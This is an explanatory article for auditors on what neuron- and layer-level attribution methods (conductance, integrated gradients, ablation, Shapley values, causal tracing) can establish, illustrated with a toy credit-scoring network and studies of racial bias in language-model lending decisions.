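# Attributing a neural network's behaviour to its neurons and layers: what such explanations can and cannot tell an auditor

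## Neurons, layers and the evidence an auditor needs

A neural network turns an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many small computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out afterwards what its parts do. Some of their methods assign part of an output to single neurons or whole layers. Others describe in words what a neuron responds to, or switch a neuron off and measure what changes. Auditors and risk reviewers may use such findings as evidence, so they need to know exactly what each one establishes.

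The developer of a bank's credit model might say that the model ignores ethnicity because "the ethnicity neuron" has no weight. This statement may well rest on a measurement, but it contains more than one claim. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to compute by hand.

### A credit model on one page

Suppose the model takes three numbers about an applicant: income x₁, existing debt x₂, and x₃, which is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. Three hidden neurons each compute a weighted sum of these inputs and replace any negative result with zero:

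- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₃)
- h₃ = max(0, x₂ + 0.5·x₃)

A second weighted sum gives the score, 2·h₁ + 0·h₂ − 1·h₃, and the bank lends if the score is above 2.75.

The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and they are the same for every applicant. A neuron's activation is its value for one particular applicant. The three hidden neurons work in parallel and form one layer, and the output is the second layer. An applicant with income 3 and debt 1 who lives in the district produces activations of 2, 1 and 1.5 and a score of 2.5, so the bank refuses. If the same applicant lived outside the district, the activations would be 2, 0 and 1 and the score would be 3, so the bank would lend.

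A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number in the network changes very slightly. Here the gradient of the score with respect to h₃ is −1, and with respect to h₂ it is 0. A gradient describes the network's behaviour only near the point where it is calculated. For an applicant with income 1 and debt 3, h₁ stays at zero when income changes slightly, so the gradient for income is also zero, yet an extra 3 of income would raise the score by 2. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to using gradients to measure a unit's importance because they remain local even when averaged over many inputs.

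Suppose that nearly everyone in the district belongs to one ethnic minority, and that few members of that minority live anywhere else. Someone who checks the activations of h₂ will find it active for minority applicants and at zero for the rest, and may reasonably name it the ethnicity neuron. Its outgoing weight is 0, so the developer's statement about the neuron is true. But the bank still refuses a resident of the district a loan that it would give the same person elsewhere, because the district also enters through h₃, which looks like a neuron for debt. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that a name, a university or a postcode can signal group membership as well as an explicit label can.

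### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, in which neurons work alongside other components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of them that much later work builds on. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from this stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running total. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP block works on one token at a time and contains a layer of hidden neurons much like h₁ to h₃. The model converts the final total into a score for every possible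 next token.

An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of entries. No neuron has a separate path to the output, because each one adds to many entries at once, and dozens of later layers may amplify, reuse or cancel what it added. When the developer of a model like this says that a neuron "has no weight", they probably mean that some method assigned it a share close to zero. The phrase can hardly refer to a single zero among the parameters, as it does for h₂.

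It is also unclear whether neurons are the right unit to study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, while whole layers seem too coarse.

### Attribution, description, intervention

An attribution is the amount of an output credited to a unit. It always depends on a baseline, the reference value it is measured against. For the refused applicant, with a baseline of zero, h₁ gets +4, h₂ gets 0 and h₃ gets −1.5, which add up to the score of 2.5. If the baseline is instead the average applicant, and the average of h₃ is 1.2, then h₃ gets only −0.3, which is also correct.

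The term "neuron attribution" can be misleading. In Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, the documentation of a widely used software library, it covers methods that measure how strongly each input drives a chosen neuron, not how much that neuron contributes to the output. The default baseline is zero. An auditor who receives a table headed "neuron attribution" should check which of the two it reports.

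Researchers usually describe what a unit responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. More than one description can fit. Both "active for minority applicants" and "active for residents of the district" describe h₂, and distinguishing them requires examples of minority applicants who live elsewhere or non-minority applicants who live in the district. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses that still need to be tested. They cite work on the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction in its activations very differently depending on which texts the examples came from.

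In an intervention, a researcher changes a unit and records what happens to the output. The researcher can switch the unit off, replace its value with the one it had in another run (activation patching), or raise or lower its value (steering).

Sources differ in emphasis on how attribution relates to cause and effect. Sharkey and colleagues describe attribution methods as attempts to measure causal importance, though often crude ones. According to the stricter account in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide one prediction among a model's inputs, gradient-based methods yield associations relative to a chosen reference, and confusing these with the effect of an intervention is a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses. The stricter account seems safer in practice. In the toy network, a unit's computed share matches the effect of removing it, because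 only a sum lies between the hidden layer and the score. In a transformer, many layers come after the unit, so the effect of removing it can be quite different from its computed share.

### Switching a unit off

Ablation is the standard way to switch a unit off. Zero ablation replaces the unit's activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average activation over some set of inputs. For the refused applicant, zero-ablating h₃ raises the score from 2.5 to 4, while mean-ablating it raises the score to 2.8.

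Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the variation around it, according to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models. The difference matters when a unit mostly contributes a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 whatever the input. Setting its output to zero may make performance collapse, even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation is also less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

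Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can damage a model's performance. The replacement deletes the information the activation carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. But the new value can also disrupt later layers, which may process the input as if it were a different one or receive values unlike any seen in training. To estimate the size of this second effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested it on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary hands something to John and the model has to supply the name "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as replacing the activation with zero (zero ablation) and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average (mean ablation). Most of the damage these two common methods measured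 in this test was therefore a side effect of the replacement value.

Mean ablation is not always the better choice, though. *Thinking Sparks!* found that it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study kept zero ablation and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. An ablation result is hard to interpret if the auditor doesn't know what value replaced the original activations.

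### What makes it an audit

ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): a systematic, independent and documented process, in which people not responsible for the object gather objective evidence and judge how far it meets set criteria. ERA's *Audit evidence* adds that the evidence must be verifiable. In plain words, an independent party tests a stated claim against evidence that somebody else could check. (That somebody is not a "second party" in the trade's own sense. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a second-party audit is one that, for instance, a customer carries out on a supplier.)

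*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and resembled evaluations more than audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system, and a verification as a check on whether a specific claim is true. They want third parties to do both, with access to non-public material, including model internals.

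Financial auditing has a usable test of what "somebody else could check" means. *AS 1215*, the documentation standard of the US accounting oversight board (PCAOB), requires the file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also keep significant information that contradicts the conclusion. The standard, whose amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, governs company accounts, not AI models. Applied to the credit model, it would require the file to name the neuron, say how someone picked it and on which applicants, and give the baseline or replacement value. The file would also have to record what h₃ does, if anybody had noticed it.

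### Five claims, in rising order of difficulty

An auditor may want to use evidence from inside a model to support any of five claims. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | In the credit model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What a unit responds to | h₂ is active for minority applicants | Activations on varied inputs, including some chosen to break the description |
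| Its share in one output | Ethnicity, through h₂, contributed nothing to this refusal | A tested description, plus an attribution with a stated baseline |
| A behaviour depends on it | Refusals in the district depend on h₃ | Interventions on many applicants, with more than one replacement value |
| This is the only good account | The district reaches the score through h₃ alone | All of that, plus a search that rules out rival accounts |
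| A behaviour is absent | Ethnicity changes no decision | Coverage of every route through the model and every kind of input it may meet |

An auditor can compute a neuron's share of the network's behaviour without knowing what the neuron represents, but needs a description of what it represents before attributing any share to *ethnicity*.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) formalises this ordering with a three-rung ladder from the theory of causation: association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A description that predicts when a unit activates is an association, and doesn't establish whether the unit has any effect. An ablation shows the effect of a particular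 replacement on the prompts tested, but doesn't rule out that another part of the model could produce the same behaviour.

In a pilot study, the same researchers graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The grading relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result reflects risky wording more than false findings, but an auditor has only the wording to go on. The fourth claim is especially fragile. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), defensible analyses of one model on one task placed the behaviour in early layers 47.9% of the time and in late layers 43.6% of the time.

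The developer's sentence combines several kinds of claim. "Ethnicity neuron" is a description, and "has no weight" is a claim about a share. "The" assumes that no other unit carries the same information, which is a claim of the fourth kind. "Ignores ethnicity" is a claim of absence, the fifth kind and the hardest to support. The evidence offered supports only the first two kinds.

A behaviour may not depend on a single group of neurons. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined how three language models infer a patient's race from clinical text and found separate groups of neurons for explicit racial terms and for indirect cues such as language or country. Amplifying either group changed the predictions, but amplifying the explicit group had a stronger effect.

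The claim of absence has a close real counterpart. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or typically White name. Approval rates were 27.13% and 27.27%, a difference well within chance. They also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into nameable features, and found no feature for race. From these two results alone, an auditor could have reported that the model has no race feature and treats both groups alike.

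But in a separate experiment, the researchers took the average difference in activations between the two groups, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the model's activations for the applications with White names that it had approved. In layers 18 to 24, this turned almost all of the 32 approvals into refusals. Differences between names from the same racial group had far less effect. So the activations did contain the information, but the search for features missed it, either because it is spread across many features or because the dictionary of features was too small.

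A multiplier of 40 is a large intervention, and it does not show that race affected any decision in ordinary use. Steering towards the White average rarely turned a refusal into an approval, and steering a Llama model did not reliably reverse decisions. The more worrying result for a bank required no access to the model's internals. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model rewrite the underwriter's instructions. The best rewrite never mentioned race but called for "social credibility" as reflected in names and regional markers. On applications held back from the search, it produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names.

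An auditor therefore has to test the outputs as well. A simple way is to change only the applicant's race and compare the results. Cook and Kazinnik did this with several open models and found differences. One Mistral model gave higher interest rates to applicants labelled Black at low credit scores, but was also more confident in approving them. Whether a model "ignores ethnicity" can depend on what the bank uses it to decide.

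## Conductance: sharing out one prediction among neurons and layers

Dividing the credit model's score among its three hidden neurons needed no theory, because the score is a weighted sum of their values. If another layer sits between those neurons and the score, this is no longer true. Each neuron's contribution then depends on the values of the others, so dividing the score requires choosing a rule. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed a rule called conductance. It builds on integrated gradients, an older method for dividing an output among a network's inputs, and shares most of that method's strengths and weaknesses.

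### From gradients to shares

A single gradient can miss a large effect, as it did for the applicant with income 1 and debt 3. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around this by adding up gradients over a whole journey. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves from it to the actual input x in a straight line. At stage α of the journey, with α running from 0 to 1, the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). Each small step changes the output F by a sum of terms, one per input: the gradient for that input times the distance it moved. Crediting each input with its own terms, over all the steps, gives its integrated gradient:

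IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

The small changes in F add up to the whole change, so the shares do too. This is the summation property, which most papers call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

A curved path from x′ to x would also satisfy it. The choice of path affects how the total is divided, but the total itself depends only on the endpoints, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

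A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and they recommend checking the total every time. An auditor can ask for this check, but it only tests the arithmetic, so shares from a badly chosen baseline pass it just as well.

Conductance splits these shares further. Suppose that every route from the inputs to the output passes through one layer, with neurons h₁, h₂ and so on. By the chain rule, the gradient for an input is a sum over those neurons:

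∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients breaks every input's share into one part per neuron. The parts that belong to neuron j add up to its conductance:

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Nothing has gone missing on the way, so the conductances of the layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the refused applicant in the credit model, with a baseline of zero, the full set of parts is this:

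| | Income | Debt | District | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +6 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Input's share | +6 | −3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

A report on the neurons would normally print only the right-hand column, which doesn't show the district. The body of the table shows that the district contributes −0.5 to the score through h₃. An auditor looking for a proxy should therefore also ask for the split by input.

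The derivation also implies that every complete layer in a plain network has the same total conductance, so conductance cannot rank one layer above another, and adding shares from two layers counts the same credit twice. This holds only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the neurons in one block carry only part of the change in the prediction. Their conductances add up to the full change only if the analyst also includes the contribution that bypassed the block.

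### Making it cheap

The formula above needs the response of every neuron to every input at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their TensorFlow implementation needed several extra gradient operators and scaled badly, so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Two months later, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. Along the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the speed at which input i moves. Multiply each speed by ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, add over the inputs, and the result is simply the speed at which the neuron moves, dhⱼ/dα. So:

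Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

Conductance is the path version of integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. As the input moves along a straight line, the layer's activations trace the path, which usually bends.

With this shortcut, the computer runs the network forwards at each point on the line and records the activations. It then runs one backward pass from the output to the layer, which gives ∂F/∂hⱼ for all the layer's neurons at once. It multiplies each gradient by the change in that neuron's activation since the previous point and adds up the results. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps but no longer with the number of inputs. However, the shortcut returns only the right-hand column of the table above, without the split by input.

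### Two networks small enough to check

The first network has one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). Its output is h₁ − h₂. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat because h₂ cancels any further rise in h₁.

At x = 2 the gradient for x is therefore 0. Conductance from baseline 0 is more informative. As x goes from 0 to 2, h₁ rises by 2 with a gradient of +1, so its conductance is 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2, h₂ rises by 1 with a gradient of −1, so its conductance is −1. The two add up to 1, which is the change in output. From baseline 1, the conductances are 1 and −1. They add up to 0, which is also the change in output, since the output is 1 at both ends.

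So the importance of h₁ for the same prediction is either 2 or 1, depending on the baseline, and both values are correct. Percentages are harder to use, because the shares are 200% and −100% of the change from baseline 0, while the change from baseline 1 is zero, which leaves percentages undefined. In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) give a hypothetical explanation that attributes half of a prediction to shape and about 20% to glare. Such a statement is safe only when the shares mostly have the same sign and the reader knows the baseline.

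Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros, which they admit is not a valid input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero, even when it is part of a blackbird in the picture. This happens because the formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Other researchers have averaged over black and white baselines, or over images from the training set.

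An applicant with "no signal" is even harder to define, since someone with no income and no debt is hardly neutral. For an audit about the district, a better baseline is the same applicant living elsewhere. The conductances are then 0, 0 and −0.5, which add up to the gap between the scores of 3 and 2.5. Readers who aren't told the baseline can't tell which comparison the conductances describe.

The second network has two identical neurons, h₁ = h₂ = x, and its output is min(1, h₁ + h₂). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0.5. The output's gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each neuron has a conductance of 0.5. Setting either neuron to zero at x = 1 leaves the output unchanged, because the other still supplies 1. Setting both to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

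In both cases, it would be wrong to read the 0.5 as a prediction of what removing the neuron would do. But an auditor who relied on removing one neuron at a time would do no better, and would report that neither neuron matters to the model's output. If both neurons carried an applicant's ethnicity, the auditor would clear a model that uses ethnicity throughout.

### The rivals

The crudest alternative to conductance uses a neuron's activation as its importance score. In many networks activations are never negative, so this score does not show whether a neuron raised or lowered the output.

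Gradient times activation corrects the sign, but it uses only the gradient at the actual input. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which y = 2x, the output is min(y, 1) and x is 1. (Their text prints max, but the example only works with min.) The output is already at its maximum, so the gradient is 0 and y gets a score of 0, although x affects the output only through y. The conductance of y is 1. The score can also be far too high. If the output is max(0, y − 1) and y is just above 1, gradient times activation gives y a score just above 1, although the output is barely above 0.

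*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018), published a few months before conductance, offers a more serious alternative. Its method averages the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron over a chosen set of inputs, without multiplying by the change in the neuron's value. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this internal influence and object that it can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron y = −x is also the network's output, and x moves from 0 to 1. The output falls from 0 to −1, and the conductance of y is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

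Leino and colleagues replied that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, while attribution measures how much of the output belongs to it. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to anything. This seems right, since raising y in the example would raise the output. Someone who plans to turn a neuron up a little therefore needs its influence, while conductance is for accounting for a score the model has already given.

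DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares the network's activations on the input with those on a reference input and propagates the differences backwards in a single pass. It has the summation property and avoids the trouble with ceilings, but it can assign different shares in two networks with identical outputs. For example, if the output is y₁ · y₂ and both values move from 0 to 1, each neuron gets 1/2. If y₂ is then replaced with two neurons whose product always equals it, y₁ and the output don't change, but y₁'s DeepLIFT share drops to 1/3 while its conductance stays at 1/2.

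*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scores units with the Shapley value from game theory. V(S) is the network's performance with every unit outside the group S switched off. If the units are switched on one at a time, unit i's Shapley value is the average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over every possible order, where S is the group already on before unit i. In the second network above, whichever neuron is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. There are too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average from samples.

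With a baseline of 0, and zero as the value of any neuron that is switched off, the methods compare like this on the two small networks:

| Method | First network, x = 2 (h₁, h₂) | Second network, x = 1 (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Internal influence | 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conductance | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
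| Shapley value | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fall in output if this neuron alone is zero | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Most of the methods agree on the first network because the neurons simply add up there. The second shows what a ceiling does.

### How well it did in tests

The 2018 experiments used two networks that are now mainly of historical interest. One was an image classifier of Google's Inception type, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Dhamdhere and colleagues measured the conductance of its filters. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image, and its conductance is the sum of theirs. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance out of 5,484, switched them off one at a time, and compared each fall in the network's score with the filter's conductance. They repeated this for the rival measures. The correlation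 was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues call that last result an artefact, because removing one filter is close to taking a gradient in one large step. This is a reasonable defence, but it means accepting that the simpler score predicted single ablations better. The reference points may also have contributed, because conductance was relative to a black image, while a filter that is switched off outputs zero. Shrikumar and colleagues removed this mismatch in a network that classifies handwritten digits by setting the ablated neurons to the values they take for a black image. They ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together and measured how far the summed scores differed from the actual change. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the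 gradient times the difference from the reference. DeepLIFT with its default settings had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the simple gradient score to do so well elsewhere.

Conductance looked stronger at finding filters that matter together. Switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's prediction for an image after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for 5 images.

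A further test trained a simple classifier to distinguish five kinds of object using the activations of a few selected filters. Averaged over four sets of labels, its accuracy was 68.9% with five filters chosen by conductance and 56.9% with five chosen by gradient times activation. With twenty filters the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%, and each set had only about a hundred test images. The test also measures the filters' association with a label, not their effect on the network's own answer.

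The other network used 256 filters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Over 100 inputs, the effects of ablation had a correlation of 0.88 with conductance, 0.99 with gradient times activation, and −0.43 with internal influence. Across about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter worked only for positive or only for negative sentiment.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also picked three filters with high conductance for "not good", looked at other sentences where those filters scored highly, and did the same for "not bad". They concluded that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because by their own account the sentences for "not good" include stray errors, and they report no search for negations that the filters miss. The 2019 version keeps the claim about negation but drops the comparison with ablation.

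Ghorbani and Zou later compared Neuron Shapley with conductance on the newer Inception-v3. Switching off the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values, out of 17,216, cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing the top 30 filters reduced accuracy to chance. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to get the same result.

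They also looked for filters contributing to a known bias in a network that guesses gender from faces. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a benchmark balanced by gender and skin colour, then removed the most harmful ones. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% overall. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised overall accuracy only to 88.7%.

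The test somewhat favoured Shapley values, which are calculated by switching units off and measuring performance over many inputs, as the test did. Conductance instead divides up one prediction at a time. But an auditor who wants to know which units a bias depends on is also asking what happens over many inputs when units are switched off, and these results favour a score built to measure that.

### Can axioms pick the right method?

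Sundararajan and colleagues had good reason to distrust experiments, because when an attribution looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the method is bad or the model is strange. They proposed first agreeing on axioms, the properties any attribution method should have, and then deriving the method from them. Besides the summation property, they required that an input the function doesn't depend on get zero attribution, that two networks with the same outputs get the same attributions, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their attributions. They argued that only path methods satisfy all of these, and that only the straight path also treats interchangeable inputs alike.

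The proof had a gap because it relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where a participant who demands more can never make the project cheaper. But a network's output can fall when an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim, as stated, is false for networks, because paths that double back on themselves also satisfy the axioms. They repaired it by adding another axiom, roughly that no input's share may be negative when the output can only rise.

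Even with a repaired proof, integrated gradients has competitors. The 2017 paper describes one, the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over many paths. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is zero, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller value sets the output. Shapley–Shubik gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

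Other researchers have started from different axioms and proved that different methods are the only ones that satisfy them. Leino and colleagues require an input's influence in a linear model to equal its coefficient, and with a few more conditions the average gradient is the only measure left. Ghorbani and Zou's axioms lead to the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found four sets of axioms that each lead to integrated gradients, but only within a restricted class of methods. Each theorem may be sound, but together they show that the choice of method depends mostly on the choice of axioms.

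The case for conductance is weaker still, as its authors acknowledge. Their 2019 paper proves, only for bounded, discrete values, that any method satisfying three axioms must follow paths through the hidden layer or an average of such paths. A fourth axiom requires that when separate groups of inputs feed separate groups of neurons, each group of neurons gets the same total attribution as the inputs that feed it.

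This rules out a straight path through the hidden layer. Suppose a network computes the output x₁ · x₂ from y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, and both inputs move together from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. A straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the hidden layer gives y₁ only 1/3. The paper prints 2/3 because it drops a factor of one half, but both values differ from 1/2. Conductance follows the curve that y₁ and y₂ trace as the inputs move, and assigns 1/2 to y₁. Dhamdhere and colleagues call their choice of path "arguably the most natural" and say that proving it unique would take another axiom.

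Two networks can behave identically and still have different conductances, and no axiom about inputs can remove this limit. For x ≥ 0, the first small network has the same output as a network with a single neuron, h = max(0, 1 − x), and the output 1 − h. From x = 0 to x = 2, that single neuron has a conductance of +1, and nothing in the second network corresponds to the −1 that belonged to h₂. A negative share describes how one particular network computes its output, and is not evidence that some consideration counted against the applicant.

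Attributions may not be useful even when the method has the agreed properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for moderately rich classes of models, any method with the summation and weighted-sum properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x a share of 1 in the first of the small networks, and would give it the same share in a model whose output is x/2. Nudging x changes the output of the x/2 model but not that of the first network. The theorem is about inputs, but conductance has the same two properties one layer up, and they don't protect it from the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then running the model repeatedly to test it, which can beat more complex attribution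 methods.

So an auditor can use the axioms to reject a method, such as one that credits a neuron with no connection to the output, but not to confirm that a particular share is correct.

### What researchers use now

Conductance is now used mostly through methods derived from it. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) traces a line from conductance to work on "knowledge neurons", which adapted the idea to transformers to find neurons that store facts, and then to searches for neurons tied to bias, language or culture. These studies generally score the neurons, keep the highest-scoring ones, and then suppress or amplify them to see whether the behaviour changes. The last step provides most of the evidence that the chosen neurons affect the behaviour.

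Taking many steps per example requires a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters, and several recent studies have gone back to a single gradient. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient times activation as a quick estimate of what zeroing the neuron would do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between a neuron's values on two contrasting inputs, such as one with "key" and one with "keys". Both methods are similar to the score that conductance was meant to replace, and like that score, they can miss a neuron's contribution when the output has reached a ceiling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer rule, RelP, which freezes a model's nonlinear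 steps before taking one gradient, and found that it did better than integrated gradients on language-model neurons.

Researchers now choose between attribution methods largely by benchmarks rather than axioms. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the scores by training. At each step, the method picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-scoring units mostly alone, pushes the others towards their values from a contrasting input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. An entry based on this method leads the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The comparison includes gradient times input, integrated gradients and direct interventions, but not conductance. The method learns an order of importance rather than shares that must add up, so the theorem of Bilodeau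 and colleagues doesn't apply to it, but it also cannot divide a single score into parts.

Papers also use the same names for different calculations. The legal study describes conductance as following a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one, but the 2018 definition uses a straight line between inputs. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) computes integrated gradients by scaling one neuron from zero up to its actual value. If the other neurons are held fixed, the gradients add up to exactly the effect of zeroing that neuron. In the second small network, this method gives each neuron 0, while conductance gives each 0.5. An auditor who receives "integrated gradients" for a set of neurons therefore needs to see the formula before interpreting a zero.

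## Tracing a stored fact to a layer, then editing it

Activation patching, which copies a unit's value from one run of a model into another, is a more direct way than attribution to find the part of the model behind a behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and then rewrote facts there. The link between where a model recalls a fact and where the fact can be edited turned out to be weak, though the two results had seemed to confirm each other and many later editing methods copied the approach. This matters to an auditor who reads that a behaviour "sits in" a layer.

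### Three runs of one sentence

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. It continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find the layers responsible, Meng and colleagues run the sentence three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, they save every activation at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before these reach the first layer. This destroys much of the information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
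3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the value that the residual stream had in the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\*(o) for the corrupted run, and P\*(o; h restored) for the run in which they restore the state h. Then:

Total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

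Indirect effect of h = P\*(o; h restored) − P\*(o)

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the about 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

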